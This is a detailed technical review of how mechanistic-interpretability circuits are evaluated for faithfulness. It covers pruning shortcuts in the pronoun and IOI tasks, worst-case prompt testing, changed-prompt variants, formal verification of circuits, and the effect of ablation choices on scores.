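| Rita | Mia | her | her | him | No |

Drori pruned the sparse model with 3,072 residual channels 100 times, changing only the random starting values of the masks and the order of the data. Drori excluded the 23 runs in which the circuit missed the target loss of 0.15, then tested the remaining 77 circuits on same-gender prompts. The score was the average probability of the correct pronoun, counting only "him" and "her".

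The full model scored 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts and 0.81 on same-gender prompts. The 77 circuits all did well on opposite-gender prompts, since they could not have met the loss target otherwise. On same-gender prompts their scores varied widely, with a large cluster close to zero.

A circuit that had lost the information about the names would score about 0.5 by chance. To score near zero, a circuit has to pick the wrong pronoun confidently on almost every prompt, which is what the rule "take the opposite of the second name" produces. A model that relied on this rule would also score near zero, but the full model scored 0.81, so these are shortcut circuits in the strict sense.

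The model may still give the second name some weight, since it does slightly worse when the names have the same gender. To estimate roughly how much, suppose that each name adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the pronoun, and that the two amounts reinforce each other on opposite-gender prompts and oppose each other on same-gender prompts. The average probabilities, 0.89 for opposite-gender prompts and 0.81 for same-gender prompts, correspond to log-odds of 2.09 and 1.45, so the first name would contribute 1.77 and the second 0.32. The first name would then count more than five times as much as the second, whereas many of the circuits seem to use the second name alone. This estimate treats every prompt as having the average probability, and same-gender prompts may be harder for unrelated reasons.

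No prompt in the discovery set exposes the shortcut, so no average over that set could have distinguished the two rules. It is less clear that the preference for small circuits led the search to the shortcut. Drori compares the circuits' scores on same-gender prompts but not their sizes. If the shortcut circuit were always smaller and the search always found the best circuit, every run should have ended with the shortcut. Some runs did better on same-gender prompts, so either the two kinds of circuit are close in size or the search often stops at whichever one it reaches first.

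Drori left out the prompts that would have exposed the problem, so it is fair to object that the experiment was rigged. With five male and five female names, as in the pronoun task, 40 of the 90 possible ordered pairs of different names have the same gender. Under ordinary random sampling, a circuit that failed on all of those pairs would have missed the target loss by a wide margin. But researchers can add missing prompts only after noticing that they are missing. That was easy here because Drori made the gap on purpose, but it may not be easy on a new task.

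Gao and colleagues' tasks probably leave less room for this kind of shortcut. The two versions of a quotation prompt differ in a single token, whereas in Drori's set, whenever the first name's gender changes, the second's does too. Matched pairs still don't rule out shortcuts, because more than one rule based on the differing token may give the right answer. For example, if a prompt contains only one opening quotation mark, "use the kind that opened this string" and "use whichever kind occurs in the text" are both correct.

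### Nodes that change their role

A circuit that passes on same-gender prompts can still be unfaithful. In one IOI circuit, Drori found a node that follows the correct rule. At the last token, it activates positively only if the first name is female, and it then makes "him" less likely. But in the full model, the same node's activation at the last token does not depend on the first name, so it can't be conveying that name's gender.

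Two other nodes behaved differently after pruning. One, in the first layer, is negative on female names in the pruned model and positive on male names in the full model. The other, from a circuit for the question task, separates questions from statements in the pruned model. In the full model, its activation at the end of a sentence doesn't predict whether the sentence was a question, so it cannot be helping to choose the punctuation mark.

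A node can change in this way even though pruning doesn't change its weights, because its activation depends on its inputs from other nodes. Suppose a node adds two inputs, one that tracks the gender of the first name and one that cancels the first. In the full model, the node's activation doesn't track gender. If pruning ablates the second input, the node becomes a gender detector, and a researcher who looks only at the pruned model will label it as one.

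This is an example of the gap in Gao and colleagues' deletion check. The full model may depend on a node for a different function from the one the node has in the circuit.

Pruning can also change where a head attends. In the full model, the head that matters for the pronoun task attends strongly from the last token to the name. Drori's circuit for this task includes the head but none of its query or key nodes, which determine where a head attends, so the head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens. The circuit still works because its value nodes, which determine what the head passes on, respond strongly to names and very weakly to everything else.

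This circuit uses the right information, the gender of the name, so it isn't a shortcut circuit. But it leaves out the step in which the model finds the name. Based on the circuit, we would expect a second name in the sentence to count about as much as the first, which need not be true for a head that picks out particular tokens.

Drori also tried a more general check, which ranks all nodes by how much the loss rises when only that node is ablated, then counts how many of the top 20 are in the circuit. Every circuit did badly. Drori rightly gives this result little weight, because the missing nodes often had dense activations with no obvious meaning and may just keep the later parts of the model in their normal range, much as a constant would.

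### A circuit for a task the model does not do

In one experiment, Drori changed the right answers in the pronoun task. The target word is "when" if the name is female and "is" if it is male. The circuit therefore has to complete "when rita went to the woods," with another "when", which a model would not learn to do from ordinary English. Drori still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05. The loss covered the whole vocabulary, so the circuit could not achieve this just by preferring "when" to "is".

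The nonsense task needs about three times as many nodes as the ordinary one, which Drori notes is mildly reassuring because it means circuit size carries some information about what the model has learned. But 30 nodes is still a small circuit, and a researcher who found it without knowing what the model does could not tell from its loss or size that it was misleading.

I would not conclude from this that pruning can produce any behaviour whatever.

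The nonsense task still depends on the gender of a name, which the model already has to compute for ordinary pronouns, so the search only had to connect that information to different words.

An experiment on image classifiers supports this reading. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) cites Drori's post and applies a similar pruning method to vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Each circuit decides whether an image belongs to a particular class. As a control, Zhang trained circuits to give the answer for that class for images of an unrelated class. In the dense model, these circuits reached 92.9 per cent accuracy on images not used in the search. When Zhang assigned the labels at random, accuracy on new images was 52.5 per cent, close to chance. Pruning could redirect a distinction the model already made but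 not create one that worked on new images.

These circuits are far larger than Drori's. They kept 19 per cent of 74,160 nodes, or about 14,000, so the search had much more freedom. But Zhang used mean ablation, so zero ablation is not the only method that produces circuits with rules the model doesn't use.

Zhang avoids the problem by training circuits on the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels. When trained on the labels, circuits from one heavily pruned model separated their class from the rest more accurately than the model did (90.4 per cent against 82.6).

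The same change would rule out the nonsense circuit, since the model does not continue the sentence with "when", but it would not reliably rule out the shortcut in the pronoun version of IOI. On opposite-gender prompts the model usually gives the correct pronoun, and so do both rules, so a circuit that uses the second name would match the model's decisions about as well as one that uses the first.

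### How layer normalisation helps small circuits

Layer normalisation is part of the reason so few nodes can do so much. A transformer divides the residual stream by its current size before each layer and again before the logits. This keeps activations in a steady range, but it also enlarges whatever is left when ablation shrinks the stream.

For example, suppose 20 nodes each add a push of 0.1 towards the right answer, and the whole stream has size 10. After normalisation, their total push is 2/10, or 0.2. Now suppose pruning keeps only four of these nodes and shrinks the stream to size 1. Their push is then 0.4/1, or 0.4, which is twice what all 20 nodes produced in the full model. If we divide by the full model's 10 instead, the four nodes produce a push of only 0.04.

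Drori found that the residual stream after the last layer is smaller in pruned models. To remove the effect, Drori ran the full model on each batch, saved the sizes it divided by, and used them in the pruned model. With these frozen sizes, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

Freezing the sizes did not reliably remove the shortcut. When Drori froze them, circuits did better on same-gender prompts in the model with 3,072 channels but worse in the model with 1,024. Drori had not expected this and offers no firm explanation, though the tuned settings may have happened to suit one model better than the other. The mixed result makes sense if rescaling and shortcuts are largely separate problems. Freezing prevents a few nodes from substituting for many, but it adds no prompts on which the two rules disagree.

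Zhang found the same dependence on rescaling in vision transformers. Freezing the sizes lowered the accuracy of circuits trained on labels by 22.6 percentage points in the dense model and by 11.3 points in a model with 90 per cent of its weights pruned. Freezing them during the search was unstable, and nine circuits collapsed to zero nodes. Mean ablation sometimes makes the stream larger than in the full model, and dividing by the smaller, frozen size then lets the numbers grow out of control. Zhang therefore divides by the full model's size or the circuit's own, whichever is larger, which stops rescaling from enlarging a small stream without causing the instability.

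### How far the results carry

The biggest difference between the replication and the original work is the kind of ablation. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, whereas Drori switched to zero ablation to get smaller circuits. A researcher who commented on the post had generally found in other experiments that mean ablation gave smaller circuits, so the advantage of zero ablation may depend on the models or the tasks.

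The shortcut result therefore does not show how often the original method would go wrong. Mean ablation might make the second-name circuit larger or stop it from working. But the two rules give the same answer on opposite-gender prompts whichever ablation is used. If some set of nodes can carry out the second-name rule under mean ablation, a low loss on those prompts will not reveal that the circuit uses that rule.

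The 77 runs are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because Drori tuned the settings once for each model and task and then used them in every run. The runs differed in starting values and data order but shared any bias in the settings. The size of the cluster near zero therefore reflects how one tuned search behaved on one model, and is not a general failure rate for pruning. The experiment does show that the failure can happen, and that two runs with the same settings and similar losses can return circuits that behave in opposite ways on new prompts.

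The models are tiny, and the tasks are simple even for this field. Larger models might offer fewer shortcuts, because their computations are harder to imitate with a handful of nodes, or they might offer more, because they contain more features to choose from. Neither set of experiments shows which is true. Another commenter on Drori's post reported similar effects in a different kind of pruned graph, where ablated nodes cancelled each other's effects in just the way needed to produce the right answer. That commenter recommended adversarial ablation, which ablates whichever parts outside the circuit damage the output most. This evidence is informal but comes from separate work.

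Drori blames the pruning method and leaves open whether weight-sparse training is a good idea. This seems right. The role changes and the nonsense circuit show that low loss after pruning is weak evidence about the full model, however the model was trained. They do not show that sparse models are as hard to understand as dense ones. Drori suggests finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to select for faithful circuits, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

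Zhang made a comparison of this kind for vision transformers, using the model's own decisions as the target, limiting the effect of normalisation and comparing circuits that matched their models equally well. Circuits in the dense model contained 15.0 per cent of the nodes on average, and those in sparse models contained 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more. In a smaller comparison without the limit on normalisation, circuits looked smaller in sparse models than in dense ones, but the difference was within the margin of error.

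That result does not refute the 16-fold difference reported by Gao and colleagues, because Zhang removed weights from models that had already learned with all of them, while Gao and colleagues trained their models to work with few weights from early on. Zhang suggests that only training with few weights lets a model organise its computation around sparsity, but did not test this. The comparison still shows that the way researchers extract circuits can change which model appears simpler.

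Zhang also tested whether the circuits contain what the model depends on. After removing 70 per cent of a dense model's weights without retraining, Zhang restored some of the weights inside the circuit for one class. Over 100 classes, this undid 93 per cent of the damage to the probability of the right class. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42 per cent. This is good evidence that circuits found with these precautions contain the right parts of the model. Like the deletion check, though, it does not show that those parts do the same job in the circuit as in the full model.

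*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) avoids task-specific pruning. It starts from the observation that one component can have different functions on different kinds of input, and uses an automated pipeline of language models to test whether people can understand individual weights over the whole training distribution. An explanation that holds over the whole distribution cannot depend on a gap in a small discovery set, such as the missing same-gender prompts.

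## Testing circuits on their worst inputs and on changed prompts

As well as measuring a circuit's average score, a researcher can look for the prompts on which its output differs most from the full model's. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested three published circuits this way. Two of them sometimes gave answers very different from the model's on ordinary prompts from their own tasks.

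### The worst prompts for three circuits

The three circuits were the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small and the docstring circuit in a four-layer model with attention heads but no MLPs. The greater-than circuit completes a span of years such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", where any two-digit number above 94 is right. In the docstring task, the prompt contains a Python function and an unfinished description of the function's parameters, and the model has to name the next parameter.

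For each task, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso drew 1,000 clean prompts and 1,000 corrupted ones, and ran the circuit on all one million pairs. They used resample ablation, so every edge outside the circuit took its value from the corrupted prompt, which for IOI mentions three unrelated names. They then measured the KL divergence between the model's output on the clean prompt and the circuit's output.

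The original studies paired prompts more strictly. An IOI prompt and its corrupted partner shared a place and object, and a greater-than prompt and its partner shared an event and century. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the original pairing, again on a million pairs.

| Circuit | Free pairing: mean | 99th percentile | Maximum | Original pairing: mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
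|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

If the model is certain of one token, a KL divergence of 5.15 means that the circuit gives that token a probability of about 0.6 per cent, and a divergence of 14.64 means a probability of less than one in two million.

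The worst IOI pair had the clean prompt "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", and the model's first choice was "Tiffany". When the edges outside the circuit were given values from the corrupted prompt, which was about Samuel, Adam and Daniel in a garden, the circuit's first choice was "them", and "Tiffany" was not among its top three.

In six of the ten worst pairs, the gift was romantic (a kiss or a necklace), although the dataset has eight objects. The researchers suspect that some parts outside the circuit do little on most prompts but become active when the object is romantic. Ten pairs are weak evidence for this, especially because four share the same clean prompt, in which Justin gives Erica a kiss. In all ten, the right answer is a woman's name and the corrupted prompt seems to name only men, so gender might explain the pattern just as well.

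Two further results favour the romantic explanation. When the researchers grouped the whole sample by object, the circuit still did especially badly on kisses and necklaces in the upper percentiles, though it also did badly on some other combinations of object and place. Under the original pairing, kisses and necklaces account for seven of the ten worst pairs, and the right answer is usually a man's name.

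For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs had the same corrupted prompt, a function with a parameter called "file", and the circuit's first choice in all seven was "file". In the worst of these, the right answer was "old", and "file" did not appear in the clean prompt. Edges outside the circuit must therefore be able to carry a parameter name strongly enough to override the circuit's own answer. Beyond this, the researchers could not confirm a general reason why some docstring prompts did much worse than others.

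The greater-than circuit did much better. Even on its ten worst pairs under free pairing, its top answer always matched the model's. The worst pairs were also predictable. They combined a late year such as 1694, which leaves only five permitted answers, with a corrupted year ending in 01, which leaves 98. If the circuit had given the corrupted prompt's answer, and both its output and the model's were spread evenly over the permitted numbers, the KL divergence would be log(98/5), or about 3.0. The measured maximum was 5.31, so the difference in permitted answers explains which pairs are worst but not the full size of the divergence.

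Under the original pairing, the model and the circuit differ slightly but systematically on the worst greater-than prompts. After "1520 to 15", the model gives more probability to round numbers such as 30, 25 and 40, while the circuit gives more to 21, 23 and 22. All of these are correct because they are greater than 20, so a test that checks only correctness would miss the difference.

### How many samples a percentile needs

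Each of these percentiles comes from a sample, so the true one could be higher. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derive how many samples are enough for a reliable upper bound. Suppose we want to bound the true *p*-th percentile of the KL divergence, with *p* written as a fraction. We draw *n* independent pairs, sort their scores from low to high, and report the score at position ⌈(*p* + ε)*n*⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up and ε is a safety margin. The reported score is too low only if at least that many samples fall below the true percentile. Each sample does so with probability *p*, so the binomial distribution gives the exact chance:

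Pr(the bound holds) = *F*(⌈(*p* + ε)*n*⌉ − 1; *n*, *p*)

Here *F*(*k*; *n*, *p*) is the probability of at most *k* successes in *n* independent trials that each succeed with probability *p*.

For the 99th percentile with ε = 0.005 and 99 per cent confidence, the researchers' table gives 1,736 samples, calculated with an exact formula. The reported score is at position 0.995 × 1,736, rounded up to 1,728, which makes it the ninth highest. On average, about 17 of the 1,736 samples should lie above the true 99th percentile. The bound fails only if eight or fewer do, and the chance of that is just under 1 per cent. Two standard approximations, the Chernoff bound and Hoeffding's inequality, would have required 2,978 and 92,104 samples for the same guarantee.

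The million pairs in the main experiment aren't independent samples, because each prompt occurs in 1,000 of them. In the docstring results, for example, one corrupted prompt supplied most of the worst pairs, and a new draw of 1,000 corrupted prompts might not have included it. The researchers suggest treating the million pairs as 1,000 independent samples, which lowers the confidence for the 99th percentile to about 93 per cent. For the run with the original pairing, they drew a million pairs independently, so the formula applies directly and there is almost no uncertainty.

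Even with a reliable bound on the 99th percentile, the remaining 1 per cent of pairs could be arbitrarily bad. The true maximum may also be higher than the highest score in a sample. A failure that affects one pair in 10,000 has an 84 per cent chance of not appearing among 1,736 samples. Drawing more samples from this dataset would not reveal failures on prompts that the templates exclude. For example, a circuit might do badly when Mary receives something other than the eight listed objects. The test is adversarial in that it examines the tail, but it finds the tail by random sampling rather than by searching for harmful prompts.

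### Missing parts or a shortcut

Under free pairing, the IOI circuit's mean is high enough on its own to reject the circuit. Even the typical pair is bad, with a median of 5.12. Checking the worst pairs is more informative under the original pairing, where the mean of 0.59 seems tolerable but the worst pair reaches 8.83.

It is debatable whether free pairing is fair. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that the published explanation of IOI gives no role to the place or the object, so changing them outside the circuit should do no harm. This is a reasonable test of the explanation, but Wang and colleagues selected their circuit by comparing the scores of two names, whereas KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary. When the circuit answers "them", part of the penalty is for choosing a pronoun over a name, a choice the circuit was never meant to explain.

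Most of the failures under free pairing look more like missing parts than like shortcuts. A circuit that follows a shortcut relies on a cue in the clean prompt, so its wrong answer should stay the same when only the corrupted prompt changes. The answer "file" came from the corrupted prompt, which suggests that the circuit leaves out an influential path. Under the original pairing, however, the IOI circuit's first choice in all ten of the worst pairs is the subject's name, which does come from the clean prompt. The circuit may be following a shortcut, or it may be failing to suppress the name because it lacks a part that helps with suppression, and these data cannot separate the two explanations.

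Later work on the same circuit found some of the missing parts. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested circuits on prompts that the full model gets wrong. GPT-2 small ranks the wrong name above the right one on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. Under mean ablation, the original circuit and three kinds of automatically found circuits matched the model's answer on 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of those it got wrong. The original circuit reproduced 15.2 per cent of the errors, although its faithfulness score was 0.956.

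The automatic methods all used KL divergence from the model's output as their target, which rewards a circuit for reproducing the model's errors as well as its correct answers. But only about 1 per cent of the prompts used for discovery were errors, so they had little effect on the average. In a separate experiment with ACDC, Zhang and colleagues gave the errors half of the total weight. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent on errors and fell from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent on correct answers. Rarity is therefore only part of the problem. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2 was wrong on 38 per cent of the discovery prompts, yet a circuit with 1 per cent of the edges reproduced 80.3 per cent of its right answers and only 54.4 per cent of its wrong ones.

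Some of this gap arises because models tend to make errors when two answers are nearly tied, and even a slightly inaccurate circuit can then pick the other answer. When the researchers compared errors with correct answers that were equally close to a tie, the gap narrowed in several of the science-question settings but remained in all the IOI settings.

They then searched for attention heads whose restoration would bring the errors back, and restored 63 combinations of head and token position. On new prompts, this raised agreement on errors from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while losing 0.4 percentage points on correct answers. Random additions of the same structure reached at most 41.3 per cent. Shifting the circuit's scores towards the subject's name, by an amount that lost as many correct answers, reached 20.4 per cent.

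Among other things, these heads contribute information about the object. Restoring them had added 137 errors. On those prompts, the researchers replaced the heads' information about the object with what the heads would have read if the object had been a snack, and the circuit then gave the correct name on 107. This supports the idea that the object affects GPT-2 small's choice of name and that the published circuit omits this influence. It does not show that romance is the relevant property. The result also comes from prompts on which the model errs, whereas the model was right on the worst pairs in the adversarial test.

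### Prompts on which the published algorithm should fail

Changing the form of a prompt can reveal a shortcut that prompts from the original templates would never reveal, as in the previous section's test with same-gender names. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) changed the IOI prompts so that the published algorithm, which suppresses the repeated name, should fail. In their DoubleIO variant, an extra sentence, "Mary was happy", makes both names occur twice. In TripleIO, another sentence about Mary makes her name the more frequent one, although "Mary" is still the right answer.

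Wang and colleagues had tried similar prompts on the full model but not on the circuit. Nainani and colleagues ran both the model and the circuit on 200 prompts of each kind and compared their logit differences.

| Logit difference | Original IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Published circuit | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Circuit divided by model | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

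The model becomes less certain as the extra mentions of Mary accumulate, but the circuit does not. It picks the right name almost every time, even though its supposed algorithm cannot solve these prompts.

Mean ablation explains this result. In the published circuit, the heads that detect repeated names receive prompt-specific input only from the second mention of the subject, a position known as S2. The ablation fixes their input from all other tokens at average values. On a DoubleIO prompt, the circuit can therefore detect that John's name is repeated but not that Mary's is, and John is always the wrong answer. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking and describe it as a by-product of the ablation.

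Attention inside the circuit confirms this account. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads, which steer later heads away from a name, divides its attention about equally between the repeated John and the repeated Mary. In the circuit, it attends more than twice as much to John.

This is a shortcut circuit in the sense used here, although an unusual one. The cue is a position in the sentence, and the person who drew the circuit introduced it by choosing which paths to keep. The cue still gives the right answer on the new prompts, so the circuit would have scored very well on a test of accuracy. Only comparing the circuit with the model reveals the problem. A researcher who trusted the circuit would predict that extra mentions of Mary do no harm, but they lower the model's scores.

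Nainani and colleagues then looked for circuits that match the model on the variants. Starting from the published circuit, they restored the paths from Mary's second mention to the heads that detect repetition. This added 10 edges to the original 110 and brought the ratio for DoubleIO from 1.285 to 0.765. For TripleIO, adding 20 edges gave a ratio of 0.778, so both new circuits score more than a fifth below the model. The researchers also found that the model and the DoubleIO circuit do better when Mary comes first, and traced part of this to an early head that attends mainly to whichever name appeared first.

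They conclude that the IOI circuit generalises surprisingly well, since all 26 heads reappear in the new circuits. That is a fair conclusion about the heads. Part of the overlap follows from starting with the published circuit, but a fresh measurement of every head's effect also ranked the same name mover and inhibition heads highest. The conclusion is too strong for the circuit with its original edges, which matched the model less and less well as the prompts changed.

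Transfer tests of this kind need a baseline, because a circuit can score better on changed prompts than on its own and still be poor on both. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports scores for IOI circuits that keep 5 per cent of GPT-2's edges, found on one form of the prompt and tested on others. With one common method of ranking edges, the circuit found on prompts in one name order had a faithfulness score of −0.12 on those prompts and 0.20 on prompts in the opposite order.

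### Proofs over whole input regions

A proof can cover every input in a region, including those a sample would miss. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses neural network verifiers to find circuits with such guarantees. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no input in a given set can make a network produce a forbidden output.

Hadad and colleagues' first guarantee is input robustness. A circuit is input-robust if its output stays within a tolerance δ of the model's output on every input that differs by at most a small amount from one of a list of example inputs. Everything outside the circuit is fixed at constant values. To test this, they join the model and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and use the verifier to check whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than δ on those inputs.

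Patching robustness varies the replacement values instead. The example inputs stay fixed, and the parts outside the circuit may take any combination of activations that the model produces on some input in a region. The circuit must stay within δ of the model for every such combination. This is the continuous counterpart of testing a clean prompt with many corrupted prompts, and it rules out circuits that work only with one convenient choice of replacement values.

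Hadad and colleagues tested the method on four image tasks: MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, traffic signs (GTSRB) and camera images for guiding a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). As in ACDC, the search removes each part in turn and restores it if the circuit no longer passes. The table compares circuits that had to pass only on sampled inputs with circuits that had to pass the verifier.

| Task | Sampled: share that are input-robust | Sampled: mean size | Sampled: time | Verified: mean size | Verified: time |
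|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the verified circuits are robust by construction, and they are only 2 to 26 per cent larger than the sampled ones. A few extra neurons or filters were enough to cover inputs on which most of the sampled circuits failed. Finding a verified CIFAR-10 circuit took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second, and about 90 minutes with the patching guarantee. Between 33 and 63 per cent of the circuits found with ordinary zero or mean ablation were patching-robust, depending on the task.

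This kind of proof rules out a shortcut only if the region contains inputs on which the shortcut fails. A small region around the prompt about Leo and Mia does not include the prompt about Leo and Alex. A circuit that uses the second name could therefore pass the input test around every opposite-gender prompt and still misrepresent how the model works.

### Four grades of minimality

Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four senses in which a circuit can be minimal, and illustrate them with a toy network. The network has two input bits, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and six nodes. Node *v*₁ outputs *x*₂. Nodes *v*₂ and *v*₃ both output *x*₁, and *v*₄ and *v*₅ both output *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, which is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1. Node *v*₆ outputs *x*₂ XOR *x*₂, which is always 0. The network combines all six outputs by XOR, and because the duplicates cancel, the result is *x*₂. A circuit counts as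 faithful if it outputs *x*₂ for all four possible inputs.

| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Toy example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular node breaks it | All six nodes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | *v*₂, *v*₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes | *v*₁ |

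The locally minimal example shows why testing nodes one at a time can mislead. Removing *v*₂ alone leaves an unwanted *x*₁ in the sum, and so does removing *v*₃ alone. Removing both does no harm. (Hadad and colleagues give the first five nodes as their quasi-minimal example, but that set is locally minimal as well, so all six make the difference clearer.)

Stronger grades of minimality require more checks. For a network with *n* parts, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about log *n* checks, while local minimality can take on the order of *n*². A single pass through the parts is enough for subset minimality if adding parts to a faithful circuit can never make it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that this property holds when a circuit must satisfy both robustness guarantees, the patching region includes the input region, and the model can produce any mixture of activations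 from different inputs. The last condition is hard to meet because activations in a real network depend on one another.

To find the smallest circuit, the researchers look for small groups of parts such that every faithful circuit must contain at least one part from each group. No faithful circuit can be smaller than the smallest set that includes a part from every group. In some runs, the ordinary search found a circuit of exactly this size, which proves that no smaller faithful circuit exists.

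None of these grades identifies the computation that the model uses. In the toy network, *v*₁ alone and the pair *v*₂ and *v*₄ are both subset-minimal and correct on every input. The first reads *x*₂ directly, while the pair computes *x*₁ and cancels it. Deleting *v*₁ from the full network makes it output 0 for every input, so the pair alone doesn't explain the full network's output.

### How close the proofs come to language models

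Hadad and colleagues verified only image models, and say that transformers remain a major challenge for verifiers. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes both this approach and earlier proofs of a model's accuracy as limited to small models. It is also unclear what a region of inputs should be for text, because words are discrete. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) represent each word by the set of all mixtures of its synonyms' vectors, which includes many points that correspond to no word.

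Ladner and Althoff prove bounds, for GPT-2 and other open language models, on how far a layer can differ from the more readable network that researchers train to stand in for it. These proofs are not about circuits. They treat each layer separately because verifiers cannot yet handle the whole model. For GPT-2, the gap grows in later layers, where they consider it large enough to make the interpretations arguably meaningless. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that a circuit stays the same after small changes to the discovery data.

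The circuit proof in *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) seems to come closest. The circuit has three edges, is part of a model the size of GPT-2 small, and chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. A solver proved that the circuit gives the right answer on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, that each edge is necessary on some of them, and that changing each number in the final residual stream by up to 0.01 cannot alter its choice. Once everything was prepared, the checks took 67 seconds.

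But Somani had to rebuild the model to make this possible. He changed its attention and activation functions, removed layer normalisation, replaced the relevant attention heads with short symbolic programs, and adjusted the weights that read from those programs. The proof also compares the circuit with a written rule for the task, not with the original model, and Somani states both limits clearly.

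In his unsuccessful attempts, the small circuits he extracted from the model in the usual way were repeatedly almost exact, but failed on some prompts outside the data used to find them. For a bracket task with the same logic as the quotation task, the only exact circuit kept all 144 attention heads. In a much smaller model with about 8,000 parameters, he installed a symbolic program and retrained the rest of the model to restore performance. In one run, the KL divergence fell to 0.0000074 even though the model could still bypass the program. The program became necessary to the model's answers only after he penalised such bypasses during training.

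## Testing circuits by changing what is ablated around them

Researchers can also keep the prompts the same and change what they ablate around the circuit. They usually ablate everything outside the circuit at once, with one kind of replacement value. A circuit that reproduces the model's answers under that ablation may fail to do so when researchers change the replacement values or leave a few outside parts intact.

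### How much the score depends on the method

Miller and colleagues identify six choices a researcher makes in any such test: how finely to divide the model; whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths; which replacement values to use; at which token positions to use them; whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one; and whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two made the same choice on all six.

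They then rescored the IOI circuit, which had recovered 87 per cent of the model's logit difference when Wang and colleagues mean-ablated the nodes outside it. Some small changes to the test raised the score, and others lowered it.

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher, with a median well over 100% at the circuit's own token positions |
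| Use resample instead of mean ablation | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Average over more reference prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts that name the giver first | Higher than with the recipient first |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The result for edges is the most awkward for the published circuit, because ablating edges tests the specific connections between heads that Wang and colleagues described. Ablating only the heads outside the circuit leaves every connection between the circuit's own heads working, including those that are not in the circuit. With the edges outside the circuit ablated, the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does on more than half of the prompts.

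The order of averaging matters because a mean of ratios can differ from a ratio of means. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's mean by the model's gives 100 per cent, but the separate percentages are 75 and 200, with a mean of 137.5. If the model is nearly undecided on a prompt, with a difference of 0.01, and the circuit's difference is 2, the percentage for that prompt is 20,000. Such prompts probably explain why Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent, and they make the mean of percentages a poor summary. But even the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, which the figure of 87 per cent does not show.

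Resample ablation had a more drastic effect on a circuit in Pythia-2.8B, a larger language model. The circuit recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean-ablating the whole model reduces its accuracy to chance, about one third. When Miller and colleagues instead took the replacement values from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, the circuit was never right. Those values carry the other athlete's sport, so the circuit had to outweigh evidence for a wrong answer as well as work without the rest of the model. The circuit's discoverers only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, so the score of zero does not refute them, but it shows that the difficulty of a circuit's task can differ greatly between mean and resample ablation.

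### What the ablation leaves in place

Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts depends on the ablation used, because the ablation partly defines the task. They demonstrate this with Tracr, which compiles a written program into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers know in advance how the model works. One Tracr model reads a string and outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each token.

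Positions are the same in every prompt, so resample ablation replaces them with identical ones, and the model still works when the edge is outside the circuit. Zero ablation erases the positions, so the circuit has to include the edge. Which circuit is correct depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task.

Conmy and colleagues judged three search methods against the circuit that zero ablation requires, although the methods use or approximate resample ablation. The methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues instead used the resample-ablation circuit as the standard and had all three methods ablate edges, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

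For IOI, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the computation that leads the model to output a name, and mean ablation if the circuit can leave that computation out. The effect of mean ablation also depends on which prompts are used to compute the mean. Averaging over sentences like those in the IOI task preserves the signal that a name comes next, but averaging over general text, as Gao and colleagues do, mostly removes it.

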